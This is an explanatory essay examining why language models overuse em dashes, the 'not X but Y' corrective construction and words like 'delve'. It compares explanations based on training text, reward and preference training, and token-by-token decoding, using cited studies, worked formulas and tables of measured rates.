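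The theory might still hold if the training text favored certain genres, because some novels used far more em dashes than was average for their time. *Oliver Twist* has 4.5 per 1,000 words, according to 99% Invisible. *Moby-Dick* has 7.8, and *Jane Eyre* has 11.1, which is slightly more than GPT-4.1 uses.

Such a model ought to resemble Brontë in other ways too. Goedecke asks why AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick* if its dashes come from books of that period, and tentatively answers that models may absorb fragments of an older style, such as its punctuation, while otherwise sounding modern. This is possible, but it gives up the advantage of the genre-selection reply. Matching explains a high dash rate when the model is writing the kind of text where dashes are common, but a request for an essay on an everyday topic should produce contemporary prose, with dashes at the contemporary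 rate.

Filtering training text for quality could raise its rate of em dashes, even without any old books. Both of the filters that Wettig and colleagues studied increased the share of essays, memoirs and similar nonfiction, and one roughly doubled it. Freeburg's eight human essays averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, twice the rate in OpenWebText. But this would not explain why GPT-4.1 uses em dashes three times as often as those essays do on average.

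Freeburg suggests that models' use of em dashes comes from markdown, a system for formatting plain text with keyboard symbols that is common in software documentation and technical forums. In markdown, dashes mark list items and separate sections. In Freeburg's theory, models learn to put a dash wherever one unit of meaning ends and another begins, and the em dash is the only dash that fits in ordinary prose. However, the em dash is not a markdown symbol, and Freeburg did not count dashes in any training text. Freeburg also acknowledges that the theory is difficult to refute, because later training could explain either a high or a low rate of em dashes.

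Freeburg also makes an argument that applies whether the habit is attributed to old books or to markdown. If the training text alone caused it, models trained on similar text should share it. In Freeburg's tests, DeepSeek V3 used 7.0 em dashes per 1,000 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 3.5 and Meta's Llama models used none. Nobody outside the companies knows how similar their training texts are, but every company needs an enormous amount of English, and it would be surprising if one had found that much without em dashes.

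### AI-written text as training data

Newer models also learn from text written by older ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the web archive where developers get much of their training text. It estimates that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimates are corrected for the AI detectors' known error rates, but detectors recognize AI text by its style, so they are probably best at finding the pages where these habits are most frequent.

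Most of the growth came from little-connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. In the least-connected group, 27.5 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 percent in the best-connected group. A filter that favored well-known sites would remove some of the AI text. But more formal writing is changing too. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) documents a rise in em dashes in congressional press releases between 2021 and 2025, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* finds one in preprints on the medical server medRxiv.

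Developers also add AI text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examines the use of models to rewrite web pages in a more useful form. In one experiment, a Llama model turned web text into more than 10 million tutorials. The DCLM filter favors pages that resemble conversations with GPT-4, so it could also select human writing that shares GPT-4's rhetorical patterns. This is a conjecture, because Wettig and colleagues sorted pages by topic and format and did not count them by rhetorical pattern.

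Copying from earlier models can't have started the em dash habit. Projected backward, the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report put the share of pages containing AI text at about 7 percent in early 2024. Much of that text presumably came from GPT-3.5 and similar models, which Goedecke says hardly used em dashes.

Nor would copying be enough to keep a habit going. Suppose that people use a construction twice per 10,000 words, that current models use it 12 times, and that 24 percent of the next model's training text is AI-written. The rate in that text is

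0.76 × 2 + 0.24 × 12 = 4.4

A new model that matched its training text would use the construction 4.4 times per 10,000 words, about a third as often as its predecessors. If its output then replaced theirs in the training text, in the same proportion, the next model would use it about 2.6 times, and the rate would keep falling toward the human rate.

The result is very different if something in later training multiplies the rate each time. Say that it triples whatever rate the model has learned. With only human text to learn from, every generation of models would use the construction 6 times per 10,000 words. With 24 percent AI text, each generation starts from a higher rate than the one before, and the models' rate, m, climbs until

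m = 3 × (0.76 × 2 + 0.24m), which gives m ≈ 16

The real effect is probably smaller, since a page with some AI text may be mostly written by people, and developers can keep using text from before 2022. But a moderate preference in later training could become a much stronger habit over several generations of models.

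## The view that rewards in later training explain them

In the last example, later training tripled whatever rate a model had learned from its text. According to the reward explanation, the tripling comes from preference training, which turns raters' slight preference for a pattern into a habit in the model. Nobody has to intend this, and the preference can be too slight for the raters to notice.

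### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater will choose each one 50 percent of the time. If they match except that one contains a corrective construction that adds 0.3 to its score, the rater will choose that one 57 percent of the time.

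Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn a higher average reward. With nothing to hold it back, the best solution would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the standard version, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point, training maximizes

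average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / old probability)

The averages run over the new model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) has the same value for every answer to a given prompt. If one answer had a higher value, shifting probability toward it would improve the total. Solving for the new probability gives

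new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

DPO aims at the same optimum.

Suppose that the starting model uses a corrective construction in 2 percent of its answers to some prompt, that the construction adds 0.3 to the reward, and that β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the construction by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20:

(0.02/0.98) × 20.1 ≈ 0.41, and 0.41/1.41 ≈ 29%

A 57-to-43 preference for a sentence pattern has raised its frequency from one in fifty answers to almost three in ten.

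The example assumes that the construction adds the same amount to every answer, that answers with and without it are otherwise equally good, that the reward model has learned the gap correctly, and that training reaches the optimum, which it may not do in practice. The result also depends heavily on β. With the same preference, the rate would rise to only 3.6 percent at a β of 0.5, but to 89 percent at a β of 0.05. Outsiders don't know what values commercial developers use, or whether they use this exact penalty.

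More preference data would not remove the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a trained model's answers can be more uniform than people's. The first is learning error, which can shrink with more data. The second is that the optimum itself may differ from how people write, which more data cannot change. Whether the optimum is more uniform depends on the reward and the starting model, so the formula shows only that amplification can happen.

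Comparing answers in pairs also hides how irritating repetition can be. A rater who sees one correction in an answer may take it for care or insight. Readers become irritated after seeing dozens, but they aren't the ones comparing the answers. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that "rather than" spread in this way, because each use can slightly improve the rating of a single answer, while the harm appears only across a whole paper or many papers.

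Raters may not even need to like a pattern for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, and use a base model's own probabilities as a measure of familiarity. To test this, *Verbalized Sampling* takes 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the answer that was more probable under a base model more helpful. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of the old probability, the optimum becomes

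new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(remaining reward / β)

Take an exponent of 2, and suppose that a base model gives one stock phrasing a probability of 10 percent and 90 other phrasings 1 percent each. If all are equally good, the stock phrasing rises to

0.10² / (0.10² + 90 × 0.01²) ≈ 53%

This could help explain why models repeat the same few phrasings. But the same formula makes a pattern rarer if it is less probable than its main alternative, so a preference for the familiar can't create a pattern that the base model shows no sign of.

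### The case of "delve"

The most detailed attempt to trace a habit to human feedback concerns single words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* examines 21 of them. To choose these, the two researchers searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that became more frequent between 2020 and 2024, and discarded those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron". From the 50 remaining words whose use rose most steeply, they kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts from summaries of about 10,000 papers. In the PubMed abstracts, "delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

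The possible causes the researchers listed were pretraining text, example answers, the model's architecture, algorithms such as the one that splits text into tokens, the request for scientific prose, and human feedback. They could test only some of these, and only indirectly. To test the training text, they counted the words in research abstracts, news and Wikipedia. ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words, and the highest rate in any of those collections was 3.2. Most of the other words were also more common in ChatGPT's abstracts, but "boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" were more common in at least one collection. News articles used "boasts" 14.1 times per million words and ChatGPT 5.4 times. A model that mixed a little journalism into its abstracts could have picked up such words without human feedback.

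To test the role of architecture and algorithms, the researchers compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a base model and a chat model that had also gone through post-training (fine-tuning and human feedback). They measured how predictable human and ChatGPT abstracts were to each version, with a lower score meaning more predictable. The base model's scores were almost the same, 1.616 for the human abstracts and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. The chat model's scores were 1.051 and 0.886, so ChatGPT's abstracts were the more predictable ones. Since the two versions share an architecture, this difference points to post-training. The comparison does not show which stage of post-training was responsible, or whether the 21 words contributed, because any feature of ChatGPT's prose could have lowered the score. The contrast was also weaker in Llama 3.1, whose base model already scored slightly lower on ChatGPT's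 abstracts.

An experiment with human raters was inconclusive. The researchers recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Overall, the raters slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, by a margin that chance could explain. They clearly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already associated it with ChatGPT. In the other pairs, they very slightly preferred the abstracts with the words. The researchers had told ChatGPT to include the words, which probably made some of those abstracts worse, since a word like "surpasses" only fits where there is a comparison to make.

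Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 and had each write the rest. The post-trained version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of these were also significantly more frequent in its text than in the real second halves. The list includes 28 of the 32 words that other researchers had named as typical of AI writing.

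In the new experiment, the post-trained model wrote hundreds of abstracts on each of 50 topics. The researchers threw out any that contained the 21 notorious words. They scored the rest by how much post-training had raised the frequency of their words, then paired high-scoring abstracts with low-scoring ones of about the same length. The 400 raters lived in countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters there. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, 4,039 ratings remained, about half of the possible total. The raters chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4 percent of the time.

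A simple test finds that chance would produce such a result less than 1 percent of the time, but it treats every rating as independent. The study also fitted a model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, and reports its estimate of 52.4 percent as highly significant. That test compares the estimate with zero rather than with 50 percent, which would be an even split. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (0.524/33.2), so the estimate is about one and a half standard errors above an even split. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

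Even at face value, the 52.4 percent preference is rather small to explain the 29-fold increase in Llama's use of "underscore". It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1, which with a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a word by 2.6. For preference training to produce a 29-fold increase, it would need a 58 percent preference or a β of about 0.03. The 52.4 percent preference was also for abstracts that differed in several words at once. The two versions of Llama also differ in fine-tuning on example answers, which may explain part of the increase.

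The raters did not like every word that post-training had promoted. In pairs where the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", they chose that abstract only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and suspect that "nuanced" had begun to stand out as "delve" had. If raters do turn against a word, the same formula gives a decrease in its odds, to about a quarter for a preference of 46.6 percent and a β of 0.1. Raters can easily learn to spot a single word, which may be why favored words go out of fashion so quickly.

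Evidence from other languages fits a common origin in post-training, though it doesn't prove one. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek compared news text with continuations by GPT-4.1. A verb meaning roughly "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, according to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). If post-training data are mostly English, the words a model overuses in other languages should often be translations of the words it overuses in English. But pretraining data also include a lot of text translated from English, which could spread the same words.

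### What raters choose

Boggia thinks human feedback is probably the decisive source of the corrective construction, but concedes that this conclusion extrapolates from studies of single words. Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in four public datasets of preferences, each containing thousands of pairs of answers with one marked as better. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o judged the answers in two of the datasets, and people judged them in the other two. The researchers calculated the factor by which a pattern changed the odds that a rater chose an answer, after adjusting for length. A factor above 1 means that answers with the pattern won more often.

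| Pattern | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

Odds of 1.37 mean that, between two otherwise equal answers, the one with "rather than" wins 58 percent of the time. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.31, almost exactly the gap in the worked example, so real data does contain a preference of the necessary size. The preference is stronger among people than among AI judges.

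The details fit this view less well. "Not only X but Y" did well in all four datasets, yet its frequency in research papers rose by only half between 2019 and 2026, while that of "rather than" rose sevenfold. The human raters liked "instead of" about as much as "rather than", yet "instead of" became rarer. If preferences like these had set the rates, the three phrases should have risen by similar amounts. The AI judges did at least prefer "rather than" to "instead of", which they disfavored, but like the human raters, they preferred "not only X but Y" to both. Commercial developers may have collected preferences with a different ranking, or something else may determine which form a model ends up using.

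Adjusting for length doesn't account for the many other differences between two answers. A response that contains "rather than" may compare options more carefully, and a rater might reward the comparison without caring about the phrase.

### What reward models and AI judges favor

Comparing edited versions of the same sentence removes most of these differences. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences with "rather than" from research papers and made two more versions of each. One left out the "rather than" clause, and the other replaced it with a clause of the same length that contained no contrast. They scored all three versions with four open reward models of different sizes from the Skywork family.

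| Reward model | Original minus deleted | Replacement minus deleted | Original minus replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

Most of the gain from the clause came from having more words in that position, since the replacement produced between 54 and 70 percent of it. But the original produced a larger gain than the replacement with all four models, and differences in how positive the sentences sounded did not explain why. Each sentence had only one replacement, so it is unclear whether the difference came from the contrast itself or from the particular information in the clause.

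Three of the four models also gave more credit to the clauses that annoyed one of the two human readers than to those that reader found legitimate. The other reader's labels showed no such difference. If commercial reward models behave the same way, training could be promoting the uses that some readers object to most.

Peng and colleagues ran a similar test on the Mandarin construction "not X, but Y", using the corrections they had sorted into needed and unneeded. They compared each original answer with two altered versions, one that reversed the order to "Y, not X" and one that kept only Y. Among the unneeded corrections, three of five reward models scored the original higher than the reversed version in 68 to 77 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth, ArmoRM, showed a weaker preference for the original.

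The fifth model, InternLM2, tended to score the reversed order higher. In a smaller set of answers whose versions had identical ratings for general quality, it scored the original higher in only 16 of 44 decided comparisons, while the first three models did so about three quarters of the time. Training a reward model therefore doesn't always produce a preference for "not X, but Y." But InternLM2 didn't clearly penalize corrections in general. Against versions that dropped the rejected half, it scored the original higher 28 times and the shorter version higher 24 times.

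General-purpose language models, which developers also use as judges, did no better at telling when a correction was needed. Peng and colleagues scored each judge's preference from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as a tie. Claude Sonnet 5.5's preference for the original over the version that kept only Y was 0.630 when the correction was unneeded and 0.632 when it was needed. GPT-6.1-sol preferred the originals only slightly, at 0.519 for unneeded corrections, but it also failed to distinguish them from needed ones. The AI judge called the sentence about Lionel Messi's World Cup title "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

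Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also done the first round of sorting the corrections into needed and unneeded. It could apply this distinction when the instructions spelled it out, but its preferences as a judge did not reflect it. The judging instructions covered qualities such as correctness, relevance and concision, but not whether each correction had a purpose. A developer might change the judge's preferences by adding that question.

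These comparisons are biased toward the original answers. A model wrote each original answer as a whole, and the researchers then changed one sentence, which may have made the edited version slightly less fluent. Matching the versions for quality reduces this problem, but the quality scores also came from a language model.

### Asking for honesty

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that people might prefer an answer with a correction in it because developers train models to be honest and to avoid overclaiming, and an easy way to look careful is to name a stronger claim and reject it, as disavowals in research papers do.

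UltraFeedback drew an instruction at random for each of its 256,000 answers, such as to be helpful or to be honest. Compared with the instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest multiplied the odds of "rather than" by 1.15 and of "not X but Y" by 1.34, but multiplied the odds of "not only X but Y" by 0.68. Because the assignment was random, the wording of the instruction must have caused these differences.

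The effect on "rather than" is small, and the models date from 2023. Other results count against the idea that corrections are just a way to express uncertainty. An instruction to state a level of confidence lowered the odds of "rather than" to 0.85 times those under the helpfulness instruction, perhaps because stating a confidence of, say, 70 percent makes it less necessary to disavow anything. The preference data also fit poorly, since UltraFeedback's judge rated answers partly for honesty but neither favored nor penalized "rather than". The experiment shows that the word "honest" in an instruction makes models correct and disavow more, but nobody has yet tested whether rewarding honesty in training does the same.

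### The raters' dialect

In a popular version of the reward explanation, models write like the people who rated them. OpenAI hired raters in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, and Goedecke accepts that "delve" may come from African English, where the word is reportedly more common. If raters there also used more em dashes, they might have favored answers that contained them.

Goedecke checked this with a collection of Nigerian English and found that em dashes amounted to 0.022 percent of the word count. The modern figure for English in general is at least eleven times as high, at 0.25 to 0.275 percent. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the two collections may contain different kinds of writing. But the Nigerian rate is also less than half of Pew's rate for web pages at the start of 2023, which works out at 0.058 percent, so the raters' dialect is a poor explanation for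 the models' em dashes.

There is little evidence for the dialect theory of word choice either. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* reports that the 21 words were not especially common in any of the many national varieties in the International Corpus of English. But most of the corpus's national collections contain only about a million words, so a word as rare as "delve" might appear just once or twice in each. The later experiment, with mostly African raters, can't settle the question because it had no comparison group from elsewhere.

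People can also enjoy reading things they would never write, so counting the dashes in the raters' own writing doesn't show whether they liked reading them. Goedecke leaves open the possibility that raters found em dashes more conversational, and mentions an interview clip in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company added more of them because people liked them. If so, the habit came from the preferences of users or raters in general and had little to do with their nationality.

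### Rewards for correct answers

In *It's Not Just X. It's Y*, an essay in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio suspects that the corrective construction comes instead from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the answers and taste plays no part. Salvaggio compares the process to two friends trying to remember when they saw a strange dog. One says Thursday, the other replies that they were out of town then, and after another wrong guess they arrive at Friday. A model that works through a problem in writing corrects itself in the same way. When its answer is right, training makes the language that led there more probable.

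The reward formula limits how far this can go. Suppose that on some problem, 60 percent of the solutions containing a self-correction are right, compared with 40 percent of the others, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With a very small β, the optimum drops the wrong solutions and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. The odds of a self-correction then rise by a factor of only

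0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

A larger β makes the factor smaller still. The theory works better for hard problems, where a model that never revises its first guess almost always fails. If 20 percent of solutions with a self-correction succeed and only 1 percent of the others do, the factor can reach 20. The limit also disappears if developers drop the penalty, because any mixture of correct solutions then earns the same reward.

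The habit would still have to spread from mathematical working to condolence notes and product descriptions. In mathematical working, a correction rejects something the model has just proposed, whereas many of the corrections that annoy readers reject an idea nobody has raised. Salvaggio's essay contains no measurements. Researchers have looked for the effect in only one open model, Tülu 3, which used "rather than" no more often after this stage than before it.

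### How far the evidence reaches

A skeptic can object that the preference data show only a correlation, and in the Mandarin results even that nearly disappears once length and the share of Chinese text are accounted for. In the data used to train Tülu 3, Peng and colleagues found "not X, but Y" in 86 of the preferred answers and 75 of the rejected ones, out of about 272,000 pairs. In the data for another open model, OLMo 2, the counts were 253 and 200. Preferred answers contained the construction 15 and 27 percent more often, but the adjusted odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04. The two datasets also share most of their prompts, so they are far from independent.

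The edited sentences partly answer this objection. When only one clause changes, the quality of the rest of the answer can't explain a difference in score. The edits show that several reward models favor corrections, strongly enough that the formula could turn the preference into a habit. They don't show that this preference raised the rate of corrections in any particular model.

A harder problem is that all of these datasets and reward models are open, while the models with the strongest habits are commercial. InternLM2 shows that reward models can score the same sentence differently, so a company's private one might reward the pattern strongly or hardly at all. Open models trained on public preferences also use these constructions far less than commercial models do. Defenders of the reward explanation must assume that the companies' raters or reward models score these constructions higher,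 or that the companies optimize their models more heavily for reward. Either is plausible, and OpenAI has traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward, but outsiders can't inspect the private data behind the more common patterns.

Researchers could use an open model to test whether rewards cause the pattern. Peng and colleagues propose training several copies of one fine-tuned model with the same prompts and the same amount of preference training, editing only the preference pairs that contain a rhetorical correction. If the copies that never see a rhetorical correction rewarded use it less than the others, and the result holds over repeated runs, then the reward caused the difference.

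## The view that word-by-word generation explains them

The remaining explanation is that writing one token at a time favors constructions that put off a hard choice. Several experts suggested it, and Oremus doubts that training text and human raters fully explain how common the corrective construction is in the major chatbots.

### One sentence, token by token

One version of the bakery announcement reads, "This is not just bread. It's a love letter to the neighborhood." After "This is", a direct description could begin in hundreds of ways, and many of them would be wrong or dull. The words "not just" suit almost any subject, so according to the theory they are both safer and more probable than the many direct descriptions.

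The next word is easy too, because an obvious description such as "bread" will do. After "This is not just bread", something grander has to follow to complete the contrast, so there are fewer options. "It's a" can then lead to "love letter" or "tradition". Oremus describes the result as a hedge between the obvious word and the clever one.

But the token "a" is also a safe way to continue after "This is". Like "not just", it suits almost any subject and puts off the description, and it is what people usually write. A model could therefore delay the description without writing "not just".

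The theory also doesn't explain why a model would write "not just" more often than the phrase appears in its training text, since pretraining doesn't favor safe openings. Reward training could favor an opening that seldom leads to a bad answer, but then the excess would come from the reward rather than from word-by-word generation.

The theory also fits only some versions of the construction. In "signals rather than artifacts" or "a tradition, not a product", the preferred description comes first, so the rejected one doesn't postpone the choice. Yet these two forms rose the most in research papers, "rather than" about sevenfold and "X, not Y" about tenfold. "Not X but Y", which does postpone the choice, rose far less.

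### How decoding enlarges a small lead

The way a program picks tokens can make a common choice more common still. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities before the program draws a token:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and lower temperatures favor the leader. Suppose that one continuation has a probability of 40 percent and two others have 30 percent each. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the first continuation rises to

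0.40² / (0.40² + 0.30² + 0.30²) ≈ 47%

*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that as the temperature approaches zero, the most probable token receives nearly all the probability. Greedy decoding always picks that token. The model itself is the same in every case, and *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) notes that temperature "does not change what the model knows".

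This arithmetic gives the safe-continuation theory a possible mechanism. Say that "not" has a probability of 30 percent after "This is", and that ten direct openings share the other 70 percent equally. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "not" becomes

0.30² / (0.30² + 10 × 0.07²) ≈ 65%

Greedy decoding would choose "not" every time, even though the model gives direct descriptions 70 percent of the probability. The safe opening wins because its competitors split the vote. But if the whole 70 percent belongs to the single token "a", the result reverses:

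0.30² / (0.30² + 0.70²) ≈ 16%

A low temperature can therefore double the rate of a pattern or halve it, depending on how the model divides probability among the alternatives. No published study seems to have measured this division for the corrective construction.

Another common setting, top-p, keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a chosen total probability, such as 90 percent, and discards the rest. At 90 percent, the remaining tokens hold at least 90 percent of the original probability, so rescaling multiplies each one's chance by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A sevenfold excess would need more than 18 such increases in a row, and a corrective construction doesn't contain that many open choices.

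### Keeping options open with a dash

A similar theory applies to em dashes. *The Optionality Trap*, an essay in an online newsletter, points out that a model must choose a punctuation mark before it produces the clause that follows. After "The policy has three components", a list is almost certain to come next, so a colon fits. After "The policy has been debated for years", the sentence could elaborate, qualify or contrast. A colon usually introduces an explanation and a semicolon a parallel thought, but almost anything can follow an em dash. The essay argues that models keep choosing the em dash because it is rarely wrong, even where an editor would prefer a comma.

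Goedecke objects that other punctuation marks are just as flexible, and doubts that "playing it safe" is a good description of how models generate text. The first objection seems right. A period allows even more continuations than a dash, since any new sentence can follow it.

Still, unlike most theories of the em dash, the essay's theory makes a prediction that researchers could check. If it is right, the gap between models and people should be largest where many continuations are plausible. Researchers could take the necessary measurements from an open model, where they can see how widely it spreads its probabilities at each punctuation mark. The essay acknowledges that the theory is untested.

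The essay also suggests that one dash makes the next more likely, because the model's own text becomes part of what it continues. *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, a small test of 17 models, found that Claude Opus 4.7 put spaces around 31 of its em dashes and none around 19, and seemed to keep to whichever style it used first in an answer. GPT-5.5 behaved similarly. The first dash evidently affects how later ones look, but this doesn't show that it makes them more likely. Clusters of dashes wouldn't show that either, because some human essayists use about 50 times as many dashes as others, so a model that imitated people perfectly would also produce some passages full of dashes and some with none.

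Goedecke considers another theory of this kind, that models use em dashes to save tokens, since a sentence without the dash might need extra connecting words. The evidence is that when models paraphrased sentences with dashes, the paraphrases were longer. Goedecke replies that a comma is often just as short, and that paraphrases of sentences without dashes might also be longer.

### Writing without a delete key

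Boggia makes a weaker claim, that generation amplifies a habit the model acquired in training. A person who writes "good, indeed excellent" can go back and leave only "excellent", whereas a model can't retract a token. But Boggia argues that a well-trained model usually produces the intended word the first time, so being stuck with first attempts isn't why models correct themselves so often.

The word order in "not X but Y" supports Boggia. The model writes "not" before X, so X can't be a mistake that the model then corrects with Y.

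What remains of the claim is that people tidy up their drafts before anyone sees them, while a model's habits appear unedited. If so, letting a model rewrite its draft should remove some of the corrections. Zamaraeva and colleagues had models rewrite whole papers after a critical review. GPT-6-sol's revisions of its papers on 2019 topics contained slightly less "rather than", down from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. The two forms together became more common:

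1.98 + 1.23 = 3.21 before revision

1.84 + 1.77 = 3.61 after revision

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used more of both forms after revising. The reviews covered methods and evidence, so the models had no instructions to fix their style. A human writer might remove a repetitive phrase anyway, but these models did not, so having the whole draft and the chance to delete from it is apparently not enough.

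Revision may not be enough to remove these patterns from people's writing either. Among 2026 papers with more than one posted version, the rate of "rather than" was slightly higher in the latest version than in the first. But the rate fell in about as many papers as it rose, and some authors may have revised with a model's help.

### Changing the settings

If decoding caused the excess, it should be largest under greedy decoding and shrink as the temperature rises toward 1. No published study seems to have counted corrective constructions or em dashes at several temperatures. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* lists temperature among the possible causes of overused words but does not test it, although Boggia cites the paper as finding no evidence that the decoding algorithm was responsible.

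In the closest test, Shaib and colleagues counted sentence templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech, in the output of OLMo-7B. When the model summarized movie reviews, 97.0 percent of its summaries contained a template under greedy decoding, compared with 95.8 to 97.8 percent under random sampling, depending on the setting. Shares this close to 100 percent leave little room for a difference, but the number of templates per word hardly changed either. It was 0.041 with greedy decoding and between 0.039 and 0.043 with sampling.

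When the model wrote freely, without a task, the gap between greedy and sampled decoding was much larger. All of the greedy texts contained a template, compared with 71 to 77 percent of the sampled ones. This gap is probably an artifact, because greedy decoding from the same starting point produces the same text every time, so any phrase in that text recurs across the collection. The greedy texts were about a hundred times as compressible as the sampled ones, as near-identical copies would be. Among the sampled texts, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 0.95 did not reduce the share with templates.

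Broader measures of style also change little with temperature. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic difference between temperatures of 0 and 1 in either language it examined. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) generated texts from 1,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. A program that detects AI writing became modestly less accurate as the temperature rose, but it relied on much the same features at each temperature.

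Temperature affects vocabulary more than sentence patterns. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which covers English and Czech, every model used at least as varied a vocabulary at a temperature of 1 as at 0, except for one model in one language. Low temperatures may therefore make a favorite word more frequent without changing sentence patterns much. A specific construction could still differ from these averages, and it would be easy to check by counting how often it appears.

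### Models that generate alike and write differently

The models in these comparisons overuse the same patterns to different degrees, even though they all write one token at a time. If writing this way were the main cause of a pattern, the models should overuse it to a similar degree.

Chambers's *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?* has the widest comparison of em dash use. Chambers sent the same five prompts to 27 models, all at a temperature of 0.7, and asked for paragraphs of about 100 words. Writer's Palmyra X5 used 2.17 em dashes per 100 words, recent Claude models used roughly 1.0 to 1.3, and eight Llama models used none. The rates are rough because each model produced only about 500 words, but different temperatures can't explain a gap this large.

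A count of zero em dashes can mislead, because a model may use a different dash instead. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote no em dashes for Chambers but wrote five en dashes, which are slightly shorter. Llama 4 Maverick wrote 13 en dashes and no em dashes in the test of 17 models. However, Freeburg checked the essays by two other Llama models for substitutes and found none in about 40,000 words. Those two models show that a model doesn't need a dash to leave open how a sentence will continue.

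Changes within one company's products are even harder to explain by generation, as these rates per 1,000 words show.

| Company | Pattern | Earlier model | Later model | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Em dash | Palmyra X4: 0 | Palmyra X5: 21.7 | Chambers |
| OpenAI | Em dash | GPT-4o: 4.1 | GPT-4.1: 10.6 | Freeburg |
| OpenAI | Em dash | GPT-4.1: 10.6 | GPT-5.4: 1.4 | Freeburg |
| OpenAI | "Rather than" | GPT-4o: 0.08 | GPT-5.6-sol: 1.62 | Zamaraeva and colleagues |

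OpenAI's models came to use fewer em dashes and more "rather than", but they still generated text one token at a time, so word-by-word generation alone can't explain the change. Goedecke makes the same argument from an earlier change, the reported tenfold rise in em dashes from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

A study by The Economist suggests that the fall in em dashes has lasted. The magazine had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its articles from summaries. According to the passage quoted in Gruber (2026), only Claude now uses more em dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT uses markedly fewer than any other writer in the study.

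Use of the corrective construction also varies between models. Among the five commercial models that Peng and colleagues tested, the highest rate of the Mandarin form was more than three times the lowest. On the same prompts, the open checkpoints ranged from zero to 1.41 uses per 10,000 characters, all below the lowest commercial rate.

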